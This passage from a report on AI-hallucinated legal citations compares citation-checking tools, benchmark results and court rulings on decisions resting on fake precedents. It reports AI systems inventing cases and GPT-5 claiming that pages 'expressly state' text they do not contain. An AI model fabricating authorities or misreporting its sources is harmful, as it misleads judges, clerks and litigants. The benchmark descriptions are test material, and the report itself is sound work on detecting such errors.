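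Checking a pincite requires a copy with official page numbers. Of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved in the Princeton benchmark, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Free Law Project's scans will fill many of these gaps, but the organisation relies on donations and has to keep buying or borrowing new volumes. It also has to remove the publisher's summaries and notes, which may be under copyright, and has built a program to do so. Courts could avoid the problem for new decisions by numbering the paragraphs and assigning a neutral citation on the day of release. Tennessee's workers' compensation courts already upload their decisions directly to CourtListener. The cost to a court is small, but judges and lawyers would have to change their citation habits, and millions of older decisions would still need scanning.

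Courts could also sign their opinions digitally. The court's computer calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the court issued that exact file, because changing a single word makes the check fail. ChatGPT could not have produced a valid Eleventh Circuit signature for *Varghese*, the opinion it made up. Liu and colleagues ask courts to provide canonical copies of opinions, and signatures would let readers verify copies they got from someone else.

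Courts would have to protect their keys for decades, and unsigned decisions would remain common for just as long. The signature is also lost when a publisher converts the file or a lawyer pastes a passage into a brief, so readers would need a link to the signed original. A signature proves only that the court issued the document. Neals' first CorMedix opinion was a real court document, so a signed copy would have passed the check even after he withdrew it.

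## Automatic citation checking by courts

Clerks and judges already look up citations by hand when something in a brief seems odd. A court could instead run every filing through a program that checks all its citations before anyone reads it. Lawyers can already buy such programs. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes RealityCheck, a tool from the software company BriefCatch that marks each citation green, yellow or red and gives a reason. ABA Journal lists others, including CaseRead, which screens up to 50,000 characters of pasted text for invented cases. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes one that university researchers built for lawyers.

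### The steps of a check

A full check has six steps. The table applies them to the *Mata* citation from the start of this report, which supports the statement that fabricating or misrepresenting citations is "an abuse of the adversary system".

| Step | What the program does | With the *Mata* citation | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds each citation and the words it supports | Picks out 678 F.Supp.3d 443, 461, the quotation and the sentence | Pattern matching, with some judgement about which words belong to the citation |
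| Match | Looks up the volume and first page | Finds a decision at page 443 | Lookup |
| Compare the name | Checks that the decision there has the cited name | Finds *Mata v. Avianca* | Lookup |
| Find the page | Opens the opinion at the pincite | Goes to page 461 | Lookup, if the copy has page numbers |
| Compare the quotation | Searches the page for the quoted words | Finds them | Lookup |
| Judge support | Compares the sentence with what the court decided | Has to notice that Castel was writing about fake opinions, not misrepresented ones | Judgement |

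A lookup should give the same result to anyone using the same database, but careful lawyers could disagree about whether *Mata* fully supports that sentence.

Even lookups need to allow for differences in case names. A program that requires identical names would flag "FOP Lodge No. 89", a correct short form of "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". But matching that is too loose might accept one of the false citations in *Shahid*, which gave "Miller v. Miller" at a number that belongs to *Miller v. State*. Quotation checks need similar tolerance, because lawyers change capital letters, add brackets and leave words out.

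RealityCheck looks up the volume, court and case name without AI, then uses AI to check quotations and whether the opinion supports the claim it is cited for. Keeping these steps separate makes sense for courts too, because a clerk can confirm a failed lookup in a few minutes but has to read the opinion to settle a doubt about what it held.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems do the whole job. They started with 323 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to write them. A program inserted errors into randomly chosen citations in 80% of the briefs, skipping the roughly one in ten citations that CourtListener could not find, most of which were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The researchers split the briefs into paragraphs, kept 1,000, and added 300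 short passages made from chatbots' answers about what a case had held. They checked all 300 passages by hand in Westlaw. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false.

| Kind of error | Number | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | Put in a random volume and page of a reporter that does not exist |
| Name mismatch | 189 | Swapped in the name, or the volume and page, of another real case |
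| Wrong pincite | 177 | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion |
| Misquotation | 167 | Had a language model change the wording of a quotation slightly |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | Had a language model alter the holding, or used a chatbot's false answer |

In one excerpt, a decision about suing parole commissioners originally concerned their powers under the D.C. Revitalization Act. The altered version refers instead to the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, though nothing in the citation itself looks wrong. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the altered holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels.

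The researchers ran most models as agents that could act several times before answering, with a limit of 30 actions per run. At each turn, the model chose one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the text of an opinion or searching the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding, each marked correct, false or pending.

GPT-5 found the most errors. With search, it found 265 of the 314 errors in the 390 test excerpts, a recall of 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without search. Its precision with search was only 40.8%, which implies that about 385 of its roughly 650 flags were wrong, or about one wrong flag per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 55.0%.

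| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case, recall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch, recall | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite, recall | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation, recall | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content, recall | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 66.4% |
| All errors, recall | 84.4% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 62.8% |
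| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 68.8% |

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The researchers' May blog post gives earlier figures, including a recall of 18.2% for GPT-5 on wrong pincites.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar search tools and the best F1 score. It missed more errors than GPT-5, but about three in four of its flags were right. It also wrongly flagged only 10.9% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, the lowest rate of any system, because it searched for the opinion when looking up the number found nothing. However, this method can confirm that a case exists without confirming that the Westlaw number is correct.

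Qwen3.6-27B found nearly all the non-existent cases and name mismatches. It is an open model, so a court that wanted only those checks could run it on its own machines instead of sending its filings to an AI company.

The perfect scores on non-existent cases probably overstate how well the programs would do in court. A program can reject a citation to a non-existent reporter without searching for any case, but chatbots usually put invented cases in real reporters. The benchmark also contains no invented Westlaw numbers, which are the hardest fabrications to disprove. Misquotations may be harder to detect in the benchmark than in court, because the researchers changed only a little of the wording, while the lawyer in *Fletcher* filed whole invented sentences.

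Longer documents would be harder to check. Of GPT-5's 49 misses, 18 happened because it ran out of its 30 actions, and another 15 because it answered in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked part of the text. It needed about 15 actions for an excerpt with three or four citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, which at that rate would take over 4,000 actions.

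A brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by a Westlaw number that CourtListener could not match. GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document from Pennsylvania citing the same case by the same number, and rightly marked the citation as correct. But this method would also confirm an invented case that a court had already repeated. A checker should therefore treat a citation in another document as a lead and keep looking for the decision or its docket.

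### Judging whether a citation is on point

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested the last step separately. The model received a passage, one marked citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, corrupted some of them, and tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

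The models caught 93–100% of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. They caught 74–93% when the replacement was another case cited nearby in the same opinion. When Verma changed only the page, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its score on wrong pages in opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%.

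One test passage quoted a Third Circuit decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that does not appear there. In about two thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation used "expressly states" or "explicitly says" to describe something the page does not contain. Such an explanation would mislead a clerk who relied on it instead of opening the page.

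Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. In 92% of the examples with quotations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, which an ordinary text search would have shown. A checker should therefore use text search to compare quotations and a language model only to check meaning. When Verma told the models to look for the quoted words, they caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations. In court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from flagging 11.9% of valid citations to flagging 36.4%.

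A wrong page is only a proxy for a misdescribed authority. Citing a case for the opposite of its outcome, as the lawyer in *Fletcher* did, is a different and more serious mistake. But both involve a real case on the right subject, and the models tended to accept anything on the right subject.

The models in Demir's experiment often chose a holding from the list when the right one was missing. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items that had no right answer, less often than any of the other nine models. But it also rejected every holding in 26.2% of the items that did have a right answer, compared with only 4.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

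Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a second model, the decision model pplx-decider, gave the same one, and sent the remaining items to a person. This reduced wrong choices from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

Demir also asked how cautious such a system should be. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best setting for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and leaves about 2% or fewer wrong. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the setting, not the company selling it. Courts should likewise choose their own, because a vendor that fixes the setting decides how many genuine citations come under suspicion.

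### How many flags would be wrong?

GPT-5's precision in the Princeton benchmark is not a reliable guide to its precision in court. Liu and colleagues tested it on excerpts in which about a quarter of the citations were false. Real filings contain far fewer false citations, so more of the flags would be wrong. The benchmark also measures precision per flagged piece of text, which may be a citation, a quotation or a statement of a holding, rather than per citation.

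Verma's figures are better suited to the calculation because they give the share of valid citations that each model flagged. If p is the share of citations that are false, r is the recall and f is the share of valid citations that the checker flags, then

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The next table applies this to 1,000 citations, using Verma's results on briefs for GPT-5 (r = 77.0%, f = 14.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (r = 54.0%, f = 5.4%), which flagged the fewest valid citations. Nobody has measured how often real briefs misdescribe a case, so the 1% and 5% rows are guesses based on the rates at which ChatGPT models invent cases. The 25% row is close to the share in the benchmark.

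| False citations | Checker | False citations flagged | Valid citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | GPT-5 | 8 | 143 | 5% |
| 10 (1%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 53 | 9% |
| 50 (5%) | GPT-5 | 39 | 137 | 22% |
| 50 (5%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 51 | 34% |
| 250 (25%) | GPT-5 | 193 | 108 | 64% |
| 250 (25%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 135 | 41 | 77% |

At realistic rates of false citations, most flags from the judgement step would fall on valid citations. If 5% of citations were false, GPT-5 could flag only about 4% of the valid ones for half of its flags to be right. It flagged more than three times that share.

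The true rate of wrong flags is probably a little lower, because Verma assumed that the original citations were all valid, and lawyers and judges make mistakes too. GPT-5 found more than ten typos in the Princeton briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Three legal analysts who reviewed samples of Verma's data agreed with the labels 84–88% of the time, so some of the flags counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

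False flags add up over a whole brief. If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 valid citations has a 96% chance of getting at least one flag from GPT-5 and a 67% chance from Claude Opus 4.6. A court could not treat a flagged brief as suspicious, because most briefs of that length would be flagged even if all their citations were valid.

Lookups cause far fewer wrong flags, provided that the database has few gaps.

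### What courts are doing

No court seems to have announced that it runs every filing through a citation checker or to have published error rates for one. The nearest examples are general AI assistants.

Two of California's largest trial courts are testing an AI assistant from the company Learned Hand, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). It uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. The Los Angeles County court began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth roughly $314,000, and six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool. Riverside County paid $10,000 for a test with seven of its attorneys. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy, but it had not published any results by May. The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it sets for law clerks, such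 as accurate research and sound analysis, but has not said how it measures them.

The Michigan Supreme Court has also signed a contract with the company, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. National Law Review's *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*, a company announcement, describes the pilot but gives no scores. In it, the company's founder describes the system as "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities. This should prevent most invented cases in the tool's own writing, but it does not show how well the tool would find false citations in a party's brief.

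Of the 51 California trial courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen said they used AI tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, or Microsoft's Copilot. Some of these tools may check citations, but CalMatters does not report which courts use them for that.

Los Angeles County has also worked with Stanford on tools that screen default judgments for defects, as Liu and colleagues mention in their blog post. A default judgment goes against someone who never answered the lawsuit, so only the court could notice a problem in the filing.

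The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, has left citation checking to filers. In November 2026 it adopted a rule requiring human review of every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

### Should courts screen every filing?

The main benefit would be saving clerks' time in courts that would otherwise check every citation, though few do. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 citations are false and that checking one takes ten minutes. Checking all of them would take 167 hours. Checking only the 175 or so that GPT-5 flags would take 29 hours and find 39 of the 50 false ones. For most courts, those 29 hours would be extra work, which they would have to weigh against the hours they now spend on hearings and penalties after a false citation comes to light.

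Screening could also help self-represented litigants. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without giving these litigants a way to check citations, the litigants may stop using AI altogether, and hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and safer. In their blog post, they suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing and give self-represented litigants easy tools for checking citations. They cite a December 2024 New Jersey guide for self-represented litigants that does not mention AI. A free checker on the court's filing page would let people find their mistakes before a judge or an opponent did.

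*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* (Walter, 2026) proposes that filers attach copies of the cases they cite and that a program review them on submission. The program could then compare quotations and page references with the attached text, even if a case is missing from free databases. It would still have to confirm that the copies were genuine.

Courts that screen every filing also don't need to ask who used AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With use that common, asking would exempt very few filings from screening.

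The most serious objection to automatic checking is that it can wrongly flag genuine cases. A self-represented litigant who finds a genuine unpublished ruling quoted in another opinion may have no way to get a copy, and so can't prove that the ruling exists if the checker flags it. Lawyers would have to answer wrong flags too, since they cite more cases by Westlaw and Lexis number than self-represented litigants do, and their clients would pay for the time.

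Parties might also never learn about a check. The AI policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only for documents written entirely with generative AI, so the courts would not have to disclose a list of flags attached to a clerk's memo. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew that the tool was being tested on their cases. The Los Angeles court said that it tested only motions that judges had already decided, but its contract allows tests on pending ones.

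Judges are free to research the law on their own, including by looking up cited cases. But a judge who sees several flagged citations before reading the argument may become suspicious of the person who wrote the brief and trust the rest of it less. The party can't respond to that impression if it doesn't know about it.

Courts that buy a checker depend on the seller for its accuracy. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis also sell research tools that make citation errors, so their checkers might be looking for mistakes their other products made. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use benchmarks like theirs to audit a product before buying it. Their benchmark is public, so a company could tune its product to do well on it. A court would learn more by testing products on its own old filings, including some with errors it has already found.

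A checker can also make judges careless about what it doesn't flag. In the 5% example, GPT-5 leaves about 825 citations unflagged, of which 11 or 12 (1.4%) are false, a much lower rate than before the check. But a checker with good lookups removes most of the invented cases, so the false citations that remain are mainly misdescribed ones, which are also the most likely to spread to later decisions. The judge therefore still has to read the cases that decide the point.

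The court's own documents are the easiest place to start. A clerk can dismiss a wrong flag on a judge's draft or a lawyer's proposed order in a few minutes, and the flag harms no party as long as the clerk checks it before anyone acts on it. Looking up the citations would have exposed the two invented cases in the *Shahid* order, and comparing quotations would have found some of the errors in Neals' CorMedix opinion. The check would have to be part of the filing step, so that no opinion could be issued without it, as Neals' was.

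### Disclosing a flag and hearing the party

A federal judge must give notice and a reasonable opportunity to respond before penalising someone under Rule 11. No such requirement applies when a judge simply disregards a citation or loses confidence in a brief. A court that screens filings would need its own procedure for notifying filers and letting them respond in those cases.

It could begin by publishing what it checks, with which tool, and how often the tool has been wrong. When the program flags a citation, a clerk would look in the court's other databases before contacting anyone, which would remove many of the wrong flags. If the doubt remained, the clerk would send both sides a short notice that states only what the search found. For a citation like the one in Lacey's case, it might read:

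> The clerk could not find "Booth v. Allstate" by name or number in Westlaw or CourtListener. Please file a copy, correct the citation or withdraw it within seven days. The judge has not seen this notice.

The notice should not mention AI, because a failed search does not show that anyone used it. The citation may contain a typo, or the case may be missing from the databases. If the notice questions what a case holds, it should quote the passage the checker relied on so that the filer can respond.

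A filer who corrects the citation in time would face no penalty, as with Rule 11's 21-day period for withdrawing a filing. This might encourage people to file without checking and wait for the court to find any errors. A court could discourage that by limiting how often the same lawyer can avoid a penalty this way.

The notice should also ask the filer to recheck every citation, because Lacey's lawyers dealt only with the two that Wilner had questioned. The clerk should run the corrected version through the checker again. In an emergency, such as a request for a restraining order, there may be no time for this, and the judge would have to read the cited cases before relying on them.

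If the doubt is unresolved after the deadline, the flag would go to the judge with the party's answer attached. The judge would decide from the text of the authority, and the ruling would name any citation the judge disregarded and explain why. The clerk could record the outcome of each flag. After a few hundred flags, the court would know how often its checker was wrong on the filings it receives, and could stop using any step that mostly flagged valid citations.

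## What happens to a decision that rests on a false authority

A decision that relies on a false authority takes effect like any other. The loser has to obey it, and if an appeals court published it, the courts below have to follow it. It stays in force until a court changes it, usually on appeal. Appeals judges ordinarily ask whether the lower court made an error, whether the loser objected in time, and whether the error could have changed the result. If it could not have, lawyers call the error harmless and the decision stands.

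Courts disagree about whether to ask the ordinary questions, such as whether a lawyer objected, when a decision rests on a false authority. India's Supreme Court sets the decision aside without asking them. A California court did ask them, and a man lost his appeal because his own lawyer had not objected.

### "No decision in the eyes of the law"

Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent money to a utilities company, and another company in the same group, Essel Infraprojects, guaranteed the loan. When the borrower stopped paying, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, citing six judgments to show that the guarantee had survived a reorganisation of the group. An appeal tribunal upheld the order in September 2025 and listed the same six judgments without noticing anything wrong. Pooja Ramesh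 Singh, a suspended director of Essel Infraprojects, then went to the Supreme Court, where her lawyer said the citations were fake.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India looked up all six authorities that a tribunal had cited. Three did not exist. Two were real judgments that did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The last citation number belonged to a case between other parties, and that judgment did not contain the quoted paragraph either. According to the bank, its lawyers had cited none of the six, and the tribunal had found them through its own research.

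On 2 July 2026, the judges set aside both rulings. They said that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result, and that courts must set it aside "even if an iota" of such material entered into it. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They expressed no view on whether the bank was right. The tribunal has to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

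This rule spares higher courts from guessing how much a fake case influenced a judge, which even the judge may not know. It also gives every losing party a strong reason to look up the citations in the ruling, which would expose more false authorities. But the bank, which apparently cited nothing false, had to begin again 22 months after winning.

The rule also requires courts to distinguish fabricated citations from copying errors. A judge who miscopies one digit can produce the same result as the tribunal, a real citation number beside the wrong parties' names. In this case, the invented paragraph removed any doubt. If a decision contained only a wrong number and no quotation, a court would have to ask the judge or guess.

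It is unclear how literally to take "no decision". Indian courts already treat some rulings as nullities, mainly those by a court with no power to hear the case, and a party can resist a nullity whenever someone tries to enforce it, even if it never appealed. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, however, the judges wrote that a court has to set aside a decision that rests on a false authority, which would be unnecessary if the decision had never existed. They also ordered the parties to leave everything as it stood that day until the tribunal ruled again. The phrase probably means only that appeals courts must always reverse such decisions, though later litigants may well argue that it means more.

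### Keeping the result and dropping the cases

In January 2026, the High Court of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had taken the opposite approach. A trial court hearing a property dispute had appointed a lawyer to inspect the land, and the defendants objected to the lawyer's report. The trial judge rejected their objections, relying on four judgments that the defendants said did not exist. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), the High Court realised that AI had generated the judgments. It added a word of caution, considered the dispute on its merits and upheld the trial judge's decision.

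There are good arguments for the High Court's approach. The defendants got a ruling from judges who knew the cases were fake, and a second hearing before the trial judge might only have repeated the result at both sides' expense. But the approach works only when the higher court can answer the question itself. Appeals judges can answer a question of law, such as whether a guarantee survives a merger. They cannot do the same when the ruling depended on which witness to believe or how to weigh several factors, because they have not heard the witnesses and cannot know what the trial judge would have done without the fake case.

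The Supreme Court took up the defendants' challenge in February and barred the trial court from using the report in the meantime. The same two judges who later decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh* wrote that relying on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. Misconduct by a judge is a more obvious reason to discipline the judge than to take a ruling away from the side that won. The judges took that further step in July, reasoning that any fake material violates "the sanctity of adjudication". The Supreme Court and the High Court therefore disagree about the purpose of reversal. If it exists to protect the loser, the court should ask whether the loser was harmed, but harm to the loser doesn't matter if reversal exists to protect confidence in the courts.

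### Losing the right to complain

In San Diego, Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked for shared custody of a dog named Kyra after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody. Its author, a blogger and animal rescuer, cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a California Supreme Court decision on the emotional well-being of the people in a custody dispute, but the citation belongs to a criminal case. Munoz cited *Twigg* in her declaration. Her lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, cited it in a letter, along with a false version of a real spousal support case, *Marriage of Teegarden*. Torres's lawyer did not look up either case.

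A court commissioner, acting as the judge, ruled against Torres and this time told the losing side's lawyer to draft the proposed order. The lawyer cited both cases in it, and the commissioner signed it.

The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice* reproduces the Court of Appeal's 5 March 2026 opinion in *Torres Campos and Munoz*. The judges had "no difficulty" concluding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies "in material part" on fictional cases. They upheld the order anyway, because Torres had forfeited the right to complain of the error by not raising it in time. The forfeiture rule encourages parties to point out errors while the trial judge can still easily fix them, and stops them from knowingly saving an error for appeal. The judges could have excused the forfeiture, but that would also have excused Torres's lawyer for not checking the cases.

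Torres's other argument, about the factors that should decide pet custody, failed because he had supplied no record of the hearing. The appellant in *Shahid* had no transcript either, but the Georgia court vacated the order in that case because it cited fake cases. Shahid had not written that order, whereas Torres's lawyer had written the one Torres appealed.

Under a strict nullity rule, one fake citation would void any order, so a losing lawyer with the job of drafting the order could insert one and guarantee the client a second hearing. Nothing suggests that Torres's lawyer meant to do this, but forfeiture removes the incentive. But it also means that Torres suffers for the failures of two lawyers, one of them his opponent's, and that an order citing no real case remains in force.

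Bonar had defended *Twigg* on appeal as a real decision and supplied more invented citation details for it. She later said she had assumed someone had checked the cases because they were in the trial court's official record. The judges fined her $5,000.

### When the opponent had warned the judge

Bethany G., a mother in Fresno, asked for an order protecting her young son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a brief citing "Enrique M. v. Angelina V.", 15 Cal.App.5th 788, dated 2005. The Cal.App.5th series did not begin until 2016, so the date alone should have raised doubts. The brief also misdescribed the statute that defines abuse, treating one of its four alternatives, fear of imminent serious injury, as something every applicant must prove.

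Bethany's lawyer pointed out both errors. The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied the passage almost word for word, changing "Bethany" to "Mother" but leaving out the same space after a section sign.

On 28 May 2026, the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) and sent the case to a different trial judge. The appeals judges reversed only after deciding that the errors had undermined their confidence in the outcome. The original trial judge had also made the ruling harder to review by ignoring a timely request for a formal statement explaining it.

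The misread statute probably did more damage than the invented case. A judge who thinks the statute requires fear of imminent serious injury could reject a claim about past blows that it plainly covers. Appeals courts have always corrected misread statutes as ordinary legal errors, and they normally ask whether the mistake mattered. Special rules for fabricated cases therefore add the most protection against the false authorities that are easiest to find and, by the earlier estimate, spread least.

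The reversal also came 17 months after the ruling and could not make up for the time the boy had gone without the protection his mother asked for. Because the opinion is unpublished, California's rules generally forbid lawyers to cite it. A Californian who warned the judge about a false authority and lost must instead rely on *Torres Campos*, which calls the error an abuse of discretion but upholds the order.

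### Should reversal be automatic?

James Mixon, the managing attorney of another district of the California Court of Appeal, proposed a firmer rule a month before *Torres Campos*. In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026) argues that fabricated authority should be reversible error per se, so that the loser never has to show that it affected the result. Appeals judges uphold a right result even if the trial judge gave wrong reasons for it. Some American judges call this the tipsy coachman rule, after an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which the coachman is drunk but the carriage still gets home. Mixon replies that appeals judges cannot assess how a court reached its result when they cannot trust the authorities it relied on.

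American courts already reverse automatically for a few errors, such as a biased judge or the denial of a lawyer in a criminal trial, partly because nobody can measure their effect. A fabricated case in a discretionary ruling presents a similar problem. Nobody can tell from the order in *Torres Campos* how the commissioner would have weighed Munoz's distress without *Twigg*. The comparison is much weaker for a pure question of law, because appeals judges read the statute for themselves. Mixon's argument therefore supports automatic reversal better for discretionary rulings than for all rulings.

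In *Citation Laundering*, published in March, Mixon (2026) described how *Twigg* had gained credibility at each step from a Reddit post to a court order, and accepted the finding of forfeiture. Forfeiture is compatible with automatic reversal. Automatic reversal removes the question of whether the error mattered, but a party may still have to object in time. Mixon also compares citations with property. The law protects an innocent buyer who relies on the official record, but he thinks it should not protect a lawyer who relies on a citation because it appears in a court order.

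He calls a fabricated case "void ab initio", meaning void from the start. That is true of the case, but it does not settle what should happen to an order that cites it along with three real cases.

### A vacated injunction and a new judge

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi issued a restraining order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In August, he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. In that order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (2025), he found that the law conflicts with the First Amendment.

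Besides the bad citations, Robinson reports, Wingate's restraining order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited declarations by four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists some of the supposed plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association.

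On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction against Mississippi's law and told the chief judge of the district to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it punished nobody. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case proceeds, so the teachers and students who sued lost their protection because of errors that came from the district judge's chambers.

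According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the ruling. That test reverses the usual burden in civil appeals, where the party attacking a ruling must show that the error did harm. A court that adopted the test would come close to Mixon's rule but would not reverse in every case.

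The decision supports that approach less than it might seem to, though. According to Robinson, the fabrications were in the restraining order and its corrected version, but the panel vacated the later injunction. The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, which is an ordinary reason to vacate. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that announced the result. The fabrications more directly explain the change of judge, since reassignment depends on whether the parties and the appeals court can still trust the judge's handling of the case. The Fifth Circuit had raised reassignment itself. News From The States reported that the court's clerk wrote to the lawyers in August 2026 and told them to prepare to argue about it.

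### Correcting the public record

Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors in the restraining order on 22 July 2025. The next day, Wingate replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version, dated 20 July, without explanation. On 28 July, the state asked for both versions to appear on the docket, arguing in a filing quoted by News From The States that the parties were entitled to "a complete and accurate record" for a future appeal.

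Wingate refused to explain further. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets judges correct "clerical mistakes" and oversights. The rule suits a misspelled name or a wrong date. Changing the list of plaintiffs and deleting the evidence of four witnesses is hard to describe as clerical, because readers need to know who sued and on what evidence to judge whether the order was justified.

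The corrected order still contained a false citation, to "Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk", supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case that July and could not find it. Fifteen months later, the Fifth Circuit confirmed that it does not exist. Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" to have the original order, which was in the appeal record only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

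If a flawed ruling stays available, people may go on citing it, but removing it hides the error from appeals judges and from anyone who relied on the ruling earlier. A court can avoid both problems by keeping the original on the docket with "withdrawn" printed on every page, linking it to the replacement, giving the replacement its true date and listing the changes. Private databases would also have to carry the warning, and whether they do depends on their own practices.

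California's appeals judges made a much smaller change to *Torres Campos* in a separate dated order, issued eight days after they published the decision. They gave the page, the footnote and the exact words they were adding, and stated that the judgment had not changed. The added text concerns a state standard directing judges who use AI to verify its output. The appeals judges thought it "equally important" that judges who do not use AI check the citations in lawyers' proposed orders.

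### Does *per incuriam* fit?

The English doctrine of *per incuriam* is the nearest established tool for dealing with a precedent that rests on a mistake about the law. Under *Morelle v. Wakeling* (Court of Appeal, 1955), it applies when a court overlooked a binding precedent or statute and some step in its reasoning is demonstrably wrong as a result. A court that relies on an invented case makes the opposite mistake, because it takes account of something that is not law.

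The doctrine still applies if the invented case led the judges to miss a real authority that pointed the other way. The overlooked authority satisfies the definition by itself, and the fake only explains why the judges missed it. If the real law agrees with the decision, no step is wrong in the sense the doctrine requires, and the decision remains binding. The difficulty arises when no statute or precedent answers the question, because the judges then overlooked nothing but made a new rule in the belief that they were following an existing one.

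Extending the doctrine to that situation seems reasonable. Judges who believe in a non-existent case are as mistaken about the law as judges who have never heard of a real one. Later judges could not easily abuse the extension, because it is normally easy to check whether a case exists.

Misdescribed authorities raise a different problem from fabricated ones, because lawyers often disagree about what a case held. A judge who disliked a precedent could avoid it by finding that the earlier court had misread its sources, so English courts have kept the *per incuriam* doctrine narrow. A broader version might have stopped the *Santa Clara* error, but it would also unsettle many precedents that rest on a debatable reading.

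A lower court still cannot use the doctrine to escape a higher court's decision. In *Cassell v. Broome* (1972), the House of Lords, then the highest court, rebuked the Court of Appeal for trying. A High Court judge would therefore have to follow a Court of Appeal decision built on an invented case until the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court dealt with it. The doctrine also affects only a decision's force as precedent, so the person who lost the original case still has to obey the judgment.

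### One invented case in a sound opinion

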